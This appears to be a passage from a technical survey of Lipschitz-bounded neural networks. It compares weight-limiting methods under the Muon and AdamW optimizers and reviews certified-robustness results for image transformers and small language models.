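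Chen and colleagues also proved that, with suitable step sizes, Muon with weight decay converges to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under this limit. Under Muon, weight decay determines which weights are allowed, whereas it usually just mildly favors small weights.

The limit requires both the bounded step and weight decay. Without decay, Pethick and colleagues guarantee only that the norm, ignoring the starting weights, stays below the sum of all step sizes, which is 200 for 10,000 steps of 0.02. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that the spectral norm drifts upward when Muon runs without decay, and traces the drift to growth in the length of the matrix's rows.

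Muon's step sizes also match the theory only approximately. Jordan's original version saves time by using a polynomial that never converges, and Amsel and colleagues report that its error levels off at about 0.3, so some singular values of the step may exceed η. If the step's norm can reach 1.2η, the equilibrium weight norm rises from 1/λ to 1.2/λ.

To compare methods, Newhouse and colleagues used a polynomial that never exceeds 1. For their 145-million-parameter model, they used one that can reach 1.145, and added another 5% for rounding errors when calculating the soft cap's strength. Greater precision does not necessarily hurt training. Amsel and colleagues designed a more accurate polynomial, and a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters reached a lower loss with it than with Jordan's.

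### Why AdamW has no comparable limit

AdamW, long the standard optimizer for transformers, controls the size of each entry in its step instead of the step's spectral norm. It divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η. The spectral norm then depends on the signs of the entries. For a 256 × 256 matrix, it is 256η if every entry is η and about 32η if the signs are random. Muon's step for the same matrix has spectral norm η.

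Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, show that AdamW does have a 1/λ limit, but it applies to the largest single weight. They prove more generally that if every step has norm at most η, in any chosen norm, then decay pulls the weights towards norm 1/λ in that same norm. For the 256 × 256 matrix and a decay strength of 0.1, AdamW limits each entry to 10, which allows a spectral norm of up to 2,560. *LionMuon* (2026), which alternates Muon steps with steps that use only the sign of each entry, also describes the region with limited entries as larger than the region with limited spectral norm.

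Even AdamW's limit on the size of individual entries is weaker than Muon's limit. Xie and Li proved it only for the point AdamW converges to, if it converges, when every gradient is computed on the full training set. Their result does not guarantee that AdamW will keep the weights within the limit at each step of an ordinary run.

Spectral normalization can enforce a spectral norm limit under AdamW because it works after any optimizer step. But a step may push the norm far above the limit, and the correction then has to undo more of the update. The soft cap does not guarantee the limit under AdamW, because it is not known in advance how much the cap will have to reduce the norm.

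### The soft cap theorem

The overshoot is known for Muon, and Newhouse and colleagues use it to set the strength of the soft cap. According to their Theorem 3.1, if a weight matrix's norm is at most the chosen limit σ_max, there is a smallest strength α for which a Muon step followed by the soft cap keeps the norm at or below σ_max.

The proof looks at the worst case. A singular value at the limit first decays and then grows by the full step, which takes it to

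k = σ_max(1 − λη) + η.

The right α is the one for which the soft cap maps k to σ_max. Finding it requires solving a quartic equation, which takes very little time. If k exceeds σ_max by less than about 30%, the soft cap preserves the order of the singular values, so those below k also end up at or below σ_max.

With a limit of σ_max = 1, no weight decay and a step size of 0.1, k is 1.1 and α is 0.159. When the step size falls to 0.01, α falls to 0.058. The correction therefore weakens as the step size shrinks, which avoids the hard cap's build-up of errors. If λ = 1/σ_max, weight decay alone enforces the limit and α is zero.

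Because the calculation assumes that every step pushes exactly along the largest singular directions, the weights can shrink more than the limit requires. At α = 0.159, for example, a singular value of 1 that the step did not raise drops to 0.94. Newhouse and colleagues note that the norm may therefore fall slightly below the limit near the end of training, when steps line up less with the existing weights.

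A softer alternative decays only the part of each singular value above a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the decay removes a tenth of the excess per step, the norm settles at 1.9 for a step size of 0.1 and at 1.09, close to the threshold, for a step size of 0.01.

### The comparison on small image networks

Newhouse and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their networks were MLPs with three weight matrices, a width of 256 and ReLU activations, so the Lipschitz bound is the product of the three matrices' norms. They paired Muon with all seven methods and AdamW with all but the two caps. Varying the learning rate and the limit or decay strength gave 1,610 combinations, 682 with AdamW and 928 with Muon.

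With weight decay and spectral normalization, which work with either optimizer, Muon reached lower validation loss at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. The paper's small transformers trained on Shakespeare showed the same pattern. With AdamW, only spectral hammer gave a competitive trade-off between loss and Lipschitz bound.

The comparison is limited because it shows only the best run within each range of bounds, and Muon had more runs to choose from. The runs also shared one random seed, so there is no measure of chance variation. The cause of Muon's advantage is also unclear. Newhouse and colleagues suggest it may be Muon's strict 1/λ limit, which fits the results for weight decay. But spectral normalization imposes a limit under either optimizer, so something else about Muon's steps probably matters too.

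In the Muon runs, the baseline was Muon with ordinary weight decay. Spectral normalization, soft cap and hard cap came within 1% of its validation accuracy with a lower Lipschitz bound, and the other methods came within 4%. A network with an enforced limit had the lowest loss, so the limits did not make training worse on this task.

The most accurate networks, however, had norm limits well above 1. The limit per matrix was 6 with spectral normalization or soft cap, and 5 with hard cap. Multiplied over three matrices, these limits allow Lipschitz bounds of up to 216 and 125.

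Most methods held the norm of the hidden matrix at or below the target for all 50 passes through the data. Spectral weight decay has no target, and spectral hammer exceeded its target for much of the run, only beginning to approach it near the end. Each Muon step can raise hundreds of singular values at once, while the hammer lowers only one. The hammer is better suited to AdamW, whose steps concentrate on a few directions, but even there it does not guarantee that the norm stays within the target.

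### The same accuracy with different bounds

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether a lower Lipschitz bound makes a network harder to fool by comparing two MLPs that both classified about 45% of the test images correctly. The one trained using Muon with a soft cap at 3 had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained using AdamW with weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8, about 500 times as large. They searched for small changes to 2,000 test images that would make each network misclassify them. Both networks are public in the repository *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*.

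As the permitted change to the images grew, the Muon network's accuracy declined slowly, while the AdamW network's fell sharply. The AdamW network gave the correct class a higher average probability on unchanged images, but it quickly lost this advantage under attack. It took a larger change to fool the Muon network.

The bounds are in RMS-to-RMS norm and must be converted to compare them with the attacks, which are measured in Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the network produces 10 scores, so the Euclidean bound is smaller by a factor of √(3,072/10), or 17.5. The Euclidean bounds are 0.87 for the Muon network and 435 for the AdamW network. A margin of 1 between the top two scores certifies a radius of 0.82 in the Muon network and 0.0016 in the AdamW network. The AdamW network would need a margin 500 times as large to certify the same radius as the Muon network.

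The result agrees with earlier work linking low Lipschitz bounds to robustness. However, the two networks differ in both optimizer and weight constraint, so this one comparison can't separate the effect of the bound from that of Muon. The attack test also does not certify robustness.

Experiments on small image MLPs do not test the main difficulties of transformers, because these MLPs are shallow and have no attention or residual connections. A limit of 6 per matrix gives a bound of 216 for three matrices but more than 10^37 for a chain of 48, so a method that barely reduces an MLP's accuracy may still leave a deep network with a useless bound. The matched pair also reaches only 45% accuracy on ten classes, so it provides little evidence of how much a low bound would hurt a network that performs its task well.

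### When the enforced limit leaks

Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix W by an estimate of its spectral norm, so its accuracy depends on that estimate. The norm is usually estimated by power iteration, which starts from a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by W and its transpose, and measures how much W stretches the result. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. W cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. Dividing by an estimate that is too small leaves the matrix's norm above the limit.

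Power iteration estimates the largest singular value less accurately when other singular values are close to it. Suppose the largest is 3 and the starting vector has equal parts in each singular direction. If the other singular values are 1 and 0.2, two rounds give an estimate of 2.9998. If they are 2.8 and 2.6, two rounds give 2.88, and dividing the matrix by that estimate leaves it with a norm of 1.04 instead of 1. Large matrices can have hundreds of singular values close to the largest, which slows the method further.

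In their 145-million-parameter model, Newhouse and colleagues used two rounds per training step and found that norms exceeded the limit by around 10%. If every matrix in a chain exceeds its limit by 10%, the Lipschitz bound rises by a third for three matrices and by a factor of 97 for 48. A bound calculated in advance from the intended limits is then too low. Computing the exact singular values after training gives a valid bound for the finished model, but this bound may be larger than planned.

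Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the singular values, and repeats this a few times. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries and undoes the repeated squaring with another root. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that the result is never below the spectral norm, however early the iteration stops. For singular values of 3, 2.8 and 2.6, three squarings give 3.07, so dividing by the estimate leaves a norm of 0.98, which is under the limit. Each round takes more computation than a round of power iteration, but *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that graphics chips multiply matrices very quickly and that the result does not depend on a random starting vector.

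## Experiments on image transformers

An image transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Pixel values can change by any small amount, so a Lipschitz bound can apply directly to changes in the picture, with no need to define a distance between words. Some researchers have built Lipschitz image transformers to make training more stable or predictions less overconfident. Others have tried to certify predictions, which has proved much harder and requires a small bound on the trained network.

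### LipsFormer and training without a warm-up

Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer to train without a warm-up, the usual period of small steps at the start. It changes four parts of a standard transformer.

**CenterNorm** replaces LayerNorm. Both subtract the mean of a vector's entries, but LayerNorm then divides by the standard deviation, which makes its slope steep when the entries are nearly equal. CenterNorm instead multiplies by D/(D − 1), where D is the number of entries. With its learned gain at the starting value of 1, its Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1), or 1.016 for 64 entries. Unlike LayerNorm, it doesn't limit the length of the vectors that enter the next block.

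**Scaled cosine attention** divides each query, key and value by √(its length² + ε), which keeps their lengths just under 1. The dot product of a query and a key is then roughly the cosine of the angle between them, so tokens with long vectors can't produce large scores. A factor τ, set to 12 in the ImageNet runs, multiplies the scores before the softmax, and a factor ν multiplies the output.

**Weighted residual connections** scale each block's output by a small learned factor, α. **Spectral initialization** divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm before training, so every matrix starts with norm 1.

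Theorem 1 of the LipsFormer paper gives a bound for one head of cosine attention over N tokens. In Euclidean distance, its Lipschitz constant is at most

(2ν/√ε) · [N(N − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (N − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + N‖W_V‖],

where W_K, W_Q and W_V are the key, query and value matrices. The bound holds for inputs of any size, which is impossible for dot-product attention. It is also very large. With 49 tokens, τ = 12, ν = 1, matrices of norm 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, it is about 577 million.

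The proof probably overstates the constant. Applying the √n theorem of Castin and colleagues to the normalized queries, keys and values gives about 15 million for the same settings. That figure still includes a factor of 10,000 from 1/√ε, because the normalization is very steep near zero.

A second theorem covers the whole network at the start of training. If the network has L residual connections, with α = 1/L, and no block has a Lipschitz constant above κ, then the network's Lipschitz constant is at most e^κ at any depth. This bound is about 2.72 for κ = 1 and about 22,000 for κ = 10. The values of κ that Theorem 1 allows make the bound far too large to be informative.

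Qi and colleagues trained LipsFormer on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They built it on Swin and CSwin, two transformers that compute attention within limited regions of the image. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly after 300 passes through the training data.

| Base design | Size | Original | LipsFormer version |
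|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Tiny | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Swin | Small | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Swin | Base | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| CSwin | Tiny | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| CSwin | Small | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| CSwin | Base | 84.2 | 84.6 |

The redesign therefore did not reduce accuracy, but the Lipschitz changes may not explain the gain. The LipsFormer networks are slightly larger than the originals and contain extra convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches. In shorter tests of 100 passes, removing these convolutions lowered the accuracy of the tiny CSwin version from 81.6% to 80.7%. This drop is about as large as this version's lead over the original CSwin.

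The short tests give better evidence about stability. Without a warm-up, the network failed to converge when Qi and colleagues put LayerNorm back, and it diverged when they put dot-product attention back. Kim and colleagues' L2 attention trained successfully and reached 81.3% accuracy. The network also diverged when α started at 0.4, even though its bound is still finite at that setting, so a finite bound was not enough for stable training. The common Xavier initialization reached the same accuracy as spectral initialization, 81.6%.

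LipsFormer has two gaps as a Lipschitz network. First, Qi and colleagues enforced the bound only at initialization. They trained with AdamW, which sets no useful limit on spectral norms, and left the matrices, the CenterNorm gains and the factors α free to grow. They note that the gains and α could easily be restricted to a fixed range, but the bound in Theorem 1 also grows with the matrices. They did not report a bound for any trained network.

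The second gap is that the released code reportedly sets ε to zero, which would make the bound in Theorem 1 infinite. Without ε, the normalization stretches differences between vectors near zero without limit, as RMSNorm does without its ε, so cosine attention has no finite global bound. This may not affect training if real images never produce such vectors, but the bound could not support a certificate.

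### LRFormer and overconfident predictions

Ye, Ma and colleagues, in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), used a Lipschitz constraint to make a network's confidence match its accuracy. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same number above 1 raises the probability of its top answer without changing that answer. Training tends to scale up the scores in this way because doing so lowers the loss on images the network already classifies correctly. The network may then be just as confident about images it gets wrong. Ye and colleagues tried to curb this by limiting the sensitivity of attention.

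The LRFormer network scores queries and keys by distance, as L2 attention does. It then divides the score by the overall size of the queries and the size of the input tokens, and multiplies it by a chosen factor. This factor was 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes.

This rule applies throughout training, but it does not enforce a bound on the whole network. Nothing limits the MLP matrices. Ye and colleagues' bound for attention covers the attention weights but not their multiplication by the values. It also has the size of the input in its denominator, so it grows without limit as the input approaches zero.

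In the clearest comparison, each method used the same six-layer transformer. LRFormer's accuracy was 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.9% and 63.0% for the standard transformer. Both differences are within the reported variation between runs. LRFormer's best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 97.2%, compared with 96.0% for an ordinary network, but this difference is harder to interpret because the baseline figures come from earlier papers that used different networks.

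Ye and colleagues also tested the six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers, which had not appeared in training. A well-calibrated network should be less sure about these than about CIFAR-10 images. In pairs with one image of each kind, the standard transformer was less sure about the house number 75.5% of the time, and LRFormer 85.0%. SNGP, an earlier method that combines spectral normalization with a different output layer, reached 82.8%. Given the variation between runs, this is too close to LRFormer's result to tell which method is better.

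A separate test compared four kinds of attention in networks that all reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 6.6 percentage points with dot-product attention, 4.8 with L2 attention, 2.8 with cosine attention and 1.8 with LRFormer's attention. But cosine attention did worse than dot-product attention on another measure, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

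Spectral normalization would be a simpler way to limit attention. Ye and colleagues warn that it makes training extremely slow, but they did not test this. They take the claim from a 2021 paper on image-generating transformers by Kwonjoon Lee and coauthors.

### Certificates from a pretrained transformer

Researchers who want certificates usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. The usual radius for colour photographs is 36/255, or 0.141, when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of this size could alter one colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each.

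In 2023, Xiaojun Xu and coauthors proposed a 1-Lipschitz form of self-attention in *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*. The Lipschitz bound of such a layer would not grow with the number of tokens, unlike that of L2 attention.

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) kept L2 attention and started from pretrained transformers. They first replaced the dot-product attention with L2 attention and trained the new layers with the rest of the transformer frozen. Then, for each layer, they alternated between moving every weight a little closer to zero, which tends to lower the layer's norm, and adjusting the weights to keep the layer's outputs on the training images close to the original outputs. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole network to recover lost accuracy.

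CertViT lowers the bound after pretraining, without setting a fixed limit on any matrix's norm. The table shows its results, with accuracies in percent, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and three datasets of small photographs.

| Dataset | Radius | Unconstrained accuracy | CertViT accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 54.5 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 33.1 | 9.1 |
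| CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 55.3 | 46.2 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.141 | 42.4 | 36.3 | 2.3 | 13.2 |

The unconstrained transformers had Lipschitz bounds between 10¹³ and 10²⁸ and certified no images. CertViT reduced these bounds enormously and lowered accuracy by at most about nine points. But even a bound of 13.2 requires a margin of 2.6 to certify a radius of 0.141, and very few correct answers on Tiny ImageNet had a margin that large.

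Gupta and Verma also applied the method to 14 transformers pretrained on ImageNet, but could certify images with only the two smallest types. ViT-T/16's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 57.9%, with a certified accuracy of 21.7%. DeiT-T's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 67.2%, with a certified accuracy of 17.3%. The next-larger ViT-S/16 had a Lipschitz bound of 72.9, so certifying an image would require a margin of 14.6, and none could be certified. The largest Swin model still had a bound of 4.1 × 10¹⁰. Gupta and Verma attribute these large bounds to a loose calculation that gets looser as networks become deeper and larger.

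The low bounds are also questionable. The Tiny ImageNet transformer has 12 layers, with two residual connections each. For the product over these 24 connections to be only 13.2, each block must have a bound of about 0.11 on average. A standard image transformer also has a LayerNorm before each block, whose Lipschitz constant can be several hundred. Gupta and Verma derive constants for the patch embedding, the attention and the MLP, but not for LayerNorm. If their calculation omits LayerNorm, the reported bounds are too low and the certificates are invalid.

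### Replacing attention with shifts

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) avoided having to bound attention by removing it. It started from ShiftViT, a network that has the general layout of an image transformer but replaces attention with a shift, which moves some of the entries in each patch's vector to neighbouring patches. The shift has no weights to learn and does not increase distances. Unlike attention, it moves information in the same way regardless of the image's content.

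LipShiFT uses CenterNorm for normalization and replaces GELU with MaxMin, a 1-Lipschitz activation that sorts entries in pairs. Its residual block comes from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced it for convolutional networks. The block computes x + Conv(x), where Conv is a single convolution, and then applies the activation. Because the sum is a linear map, its norm can be estimated directly, which avoids the overestimate from the addition rule.

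LipShiFT also uses the loss function of Hu and colleagues. This loss raises the score of each wrong class by the most it could gain on the correct class within the target radius under the current Lipschitz bound. Training can lower the loss by widening the margins or by reducing the bound. The loss therefore favors a smaller bound throughout training but sets no fixed limit on it.

On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT had 71.8% accuracy and 63.2% certified accuracy, and the latter was almost twice CertViT's. Its Lipschitz bound was 192, compared with 9.1 for CertViT. By the usual formula, LipShiFT needs a margin of about 38 to certify an image, while CertViT needs only 1.8. LipShiFT still certified more images because its training produced much larger margins. Menon and colleagues compared it with other certified networks but not with an unconstrained ShiftViT, so it is unclear how much the constraints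 reduce accuracy.

They also describe LipShiFT, which has 49 million parameters, as nearly half the size of the CertViT network for Tiny ImageNet, which they list at 91 million. Gupta and Verma give 9.1 million for the CertViT network, which makes LipShiFT about five times as large.

One step in LipShiFT's calculation may make the certified figures too high. Menon and colleagues multiply the bound by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate, the share of values that training randomly sets to zero. PyTorch, which they used, switches dropout off at test time, and dropout does not make the finished network less sensitive. When they varied p from 0.1 to 0.6, the highest rate gave the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this scaling.

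Under a suite of attacks, the network still classified 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, just above its certified accuracy of 63.2%. This is consistent with the certificates, because a valid certified accuracy can never exceed the accuracy under attack, but it doesn't prove that each certificate is correct.

Software errors can cause similar problems. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and coauthors, who found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the certification method that Hu and colleagues extended. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded.

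### The gap to convolutional networks

The best certified results for images come from convolutional networks. The table compares accuracy and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141, in per cent. LiResNet is the network of Hu and colleagues, and CHORD LiResNet is a 2024 successor by some of the same researchers. Both were trained on additional generated images.

| Network | Mixes patches or pixels by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
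|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| LiResNet | Convolutions | 82.1 / 70.0 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 |
| CHORD LiResNet | Convolutions | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

Extra data explains only a small part of the difference. With five million generated images, LipShiFT's certified accuracy rose to 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on CIFAR-100, still well below both LiResNets. On full ImageNet, LiResNet reached a certified accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 21.7% for the better of the two CertViT models.

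Gupta and Verma also applied CertViT to convolutional networks, which allows a closer comparison between the two architectures. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with about 2.5 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 69.1%, more than twice that of their transformer with 4.1 million parameters. The method worked much better without attention, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

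A loose bound is only part of the explanation. Attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 transformer's accuracy to 42.7%, so even a perfect calculation could not have certified more. The network was easier to fool than LipShiFT. On ImageNet, looseness could matter more. ViT-S/16 classified 51.3% of a sample of images correctly under attack but had a certified accuracy of zero. Some of those answers may have been safe even though the bound could not prove it, or a stronger attack might have changed them.

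Hu and colleagues also tried to certify transformers. Their linear residual block tightened the bound for the residual connections, but attention was a bigger obstacle. They tested several Lipschitz replacements for attention, and none came close to LiResNet's certified accuracy.

As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer that had closed this gap. The closest recent candidate they describe is LipNeXt, which Kai Hu and coauthors presented in 2026 as a way to extend Lipschitz certification to networks with billions of parameters. Each of its layers multiplies the input by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some entries to neighbouring positions and multiplies by that matrix's transpose. Every step preserves distances, so the layer is exactly 1-Lipschitz. But LipNeXt, like LipShiFT, uses shifts instead of attention.

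## Experiments on language models

Lipschitz language models have so far kept attention, unlike the image networks with the best certificates, and made it less sensitive. Early work reduced sensitivity only in the attention blocks, and later work reduced it throughout the network.

### A character-level test from 2021

Kim and colleagues tested their L2 attention on small transformers that predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They changed one thing at a time and tuned the models on a validation set. Scoring pairs of tokens by distance instead of dot product left the test loss almost unchanged. Using the same matrix for queries and keys, which L2 attention needs for its Lipschitz bound, raised the loss slightly. Sharing the matrix also removes parameters, but adding the same number back elsewhere did not lower the loss.

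In the last version, they divided the output of each attention block by the block's Lipschitz bound, so that the block's Lipschitz constant could not exceed 1. At equal depth, this "contractive" version predicted noticeably worse. In further runs with a fixed learning rate, extra layers made up for most of the difference. The table gives each model's lowest test loss (lower is better).

| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2 attention | Contractive L2 attention |
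|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | did not train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | did not train | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | did not train | 1.034 | 1.031 |

The contractive model needed 16 layers to reach 1.029, while dot-product attention reached 1.017 with 8. The contractive model's main disadvantage was therefore the extra computation. Each figure is the best test-set result recorded during its run, so gaps of about 0.01 mean little.

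Models with either kind of L2 attention could be trained with 18 layers, the most that fit on one GPU. Kim and colleagues link this to how attention behaves near zero. They fed trained one-layer models a text with one token at zero and the others at random positions. The outputs of L2 attention covered about the same range as the inputs, while the outputs of dot-product attention covered a much wider range.

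None of these transformers had a useful Lipschitz bound as a whole, because their MLP matrices were unconstrained. The experiment measured the drawbacks of bounding attention, which are only some of the drawbacks of bounding a whole language model.

### The modular norm

Newhouse and colleagues limited every weight matrix in a language model. Much of their architecture comes from *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024), in which Large, Liu and colleagues had a different aim, to make a learning rate tuned on a small network also suit a larger one. A learning rate often doesn't transfer this way, because the same step size can change the output of a wide or deep network much more than that of a small one.

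Their solution was to measure each update by how far it can move the network's output. They give every part of the network, which they call a module, three attributes:

- a **norm**, which measures changes to the module's weights;
- a **sensitivity**, which is a Lipschitz bound with respect to the module's input;
- a **mass**, which the user chooses to set how much of the learning takes place in that module.

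Sensitivities combine by the usual rules for Lipschitz bounds. A change to an early layer reaches the output through all the later layers, so its size is multiplied by their sensitivities. If a layer's weights change by 0.1 and the later layers have a combined sensitivity of 3, the change counts as 0.3, before an adjustment for mass. The **modular norm** of an update is the largest adjusted value across the layers.

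Dividing each layer's update by its norm makes every layer learn at a set rate. Large and colleagues trained small GPT models on web text this way and found that the best learning rate stayed about the same when they varied the width and the number of layers.

Ordinary residual connections would let the sensitivity grow with depth, so Large and colleagues introduced the weighted average described earlier. With L residual connections, the input has a weight of (L − 1)/L and the block's output a weight of 1/L. This prevents the growth in sensitivity, and they proved that it also keeps the network's curvature (how quickly its slopes change) from growing with depth.

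These guarantees require weight norms of at most 1. Large and colleagues started training with weights that met this limit but let their norms grow, and suggested enforcing the limit as future work. A year later, Newhouse and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, enforced it.

### A transformer without normalization layers

Attention needed another change because its usual scaling can leave large scores. Transformers normally divide the dot product of each query and key by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. This suits unrelated vectors, whose dot product is typically about √d in magnitude if their entries are random with mean 0 and variance 1. But training can align queries with keys, and two identical vectors of RMS norm 1 have a dot product of d. For d = 128, dividing by √d would still leave a score of 11.3.

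Large and colleagues divide the query-key dot products by d instead of √d. They proved that attention is then 1-Lipschitz as a function of its queries, keys and values, as long as all three have an RMS norm of at most 1. Since each token's vector supplies all three, the addition rule raises the bound to 3, so they multiply the output by 1/3 to bring it back to 1.

Unlike Large and colleagues, who kept LayerNorm, Newhouse and colleagues removed every normalization layer, including the one that many recent models apply to queries and keys. They also removed a tanh function that kept the logits small, and they used their rescaled GELU. Each token's embedding has an RMS norm of at most 1. After every training step, one of the operations described earlier, such as the soft cap, brings the other matrices back to the chosen limit.

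A limit of 1 gives the network very little freedom. All attention scores then lie between −1 and 1, so no token can receive more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single relevant token gets at most 0.73% of the attention. A user can multiply the scores by a larger factor, but this raises the Lipschitz bound. The residual connections are also restrictive, because with 24 of them, each block contributes only 1/24 of the new vector, and the original embedding still has a weight of 36% at the end.

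Raising the limit to 8 removes most of these restrictions. If the input to attention has an RMS norm of 1, scores can reach 64, enough to put nearly all the weight on one token. Two matrices in a row can also lengthen a vector 64 times, so a block can outweigh the rest of the average. But the overall bound then grows with depth. If every block had a bound of 10, each connection would have a bound of 23/24 + 10/24, or 1.375, and 24 connections together would have a bound of about 2,090.

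### Shakespeare

On a small task, this design worked well with a low Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues trained about 800 transformers with 2 million parameters each to predict the next character in about a million characters of Shakespeare's plays. They varied the optimizer, the constraint method, its strength and the learning rate. Their repository, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, labels the data as word-level, but the losses are far too low for predicting whole words.

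A model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of held-out characters correctly, with a loss of 1.29. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right character, so 1.29 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 3.6. The comparison model, from Andrej Karpathy's widely used nanoGPT code, had a loss of 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 4.3.

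The constrained model was also smaller and trained for less time, with 3 layers of width 256 and 2,000 training steps, compared with 6 layers of width 384 and 5,000 steps for Karpathy's. However, the comparison doesn't show that a Lipschitz bound improves predictions. Karpathy's model used AdamW instead of Muon, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that it may be poorly tuned. They could also choose their own result from hundreds of runs.

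Comparing the paper's own runs is more informative. The lowest loss, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of 6.02, and none of the runs with ordinary weight decay did better under either optimizer. On this task, enforcing a bound did not visibly raise the loss, though tightening it from about 6 to 2 raised the loss by 0.09.

Reaching a competitive loss with a bound below 2 required weight limits of around 2 instead of 1. Newhouse and colleagues also had to set each layer's learning rate to half that of the next layer, and they do not know why this was necessary.

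### Web text

Newhouse and colleagues ran a harder test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. The text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Many people had already tuned the contest's model, so it is a much stronger baseline than the Shakespeare baseline. The record from February 2025 took about 3 minutes and 0.7 billion tokens.

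They replaced the parts of this model that have no Lipschitz bound and limited its weights. The resulting transformer has 145 million parameters. The table shows their results. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out tokens for which the model's top prediction was right.

| Model | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 39.4 | 3.280 |
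| Modula baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 37.4 | 3.491 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 | 36.5 | 3.567 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10^134 | 0.7 | 36.2 | 3.582 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10^105 | 0.7 | 34.8 | 3.810 |
| Retrained LipsFormer | none after the start | 10^130 | 0.7 | 30.1 | 4.130 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 | 5.047 |
| Lipschitz design without weight limits | none | none | 0.7 | diverged | diverged |
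| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 | 39.5 | 3.280 |

The model with a bound of 10 learned something about language, but far less than the others. Its loss corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 156 for the right token, compared with 1 in 27 for the speedrun baseline. Most of its bound comes from the last step, which multiplies the logits by 8. The rest of the network has a bound of at most 1.25, close to the intended limit of 1.

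The run that diverged used the same redesigned residual connections and attention, also without normalization, but did not limit the weights. In this architecture, weight limits therefore stabilized training, as normalization layers usually do. The model with a bound of 10^264 also trained successfully, so a small Lipschitz bound was not necessary for stability. Ordinary transformers train well without any global bound, and Brau and colleagues consider it an open question whether the Lipschitz property is essential for training.

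### The retrained LipsFormer

Newhouse and colleagues also rebuilt the LipsFormer of Qi and colleagues as a language model, keeping its four main changes to the standard transformer. They set the constant ε in its attention to 10⁻⁶ instead of zero to give the network a finite bound. They trained it with Muon to make the comparison fairer. With AdamW, which the original used, it reached only 22.7% accuracy.

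LipsFormer's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below that of the soft-cap model, although their reported bounds are about equally useless. This suggests that limiting the weights throughout training does not have to hurt more than limiting them only at the start. But the difference may instead come from a setting copied into the language version of LipsFormer, which skips each residual connection half of the time during training. This helps prevent overfitting when a network sees the same images hundreds of times, but it may slow learning in a short run on fresh web text.

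The bound of 10^130 is also doubtful. The theorem of Qi and colleagues uses the number of tokens, but Newhouse and colleagues replaced it with 128, the dimension of an attention head. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the bound for each of the 12 attention blocks would be about 64 times as large, which would raise the network's bound by almost 22 orders of magnitude.

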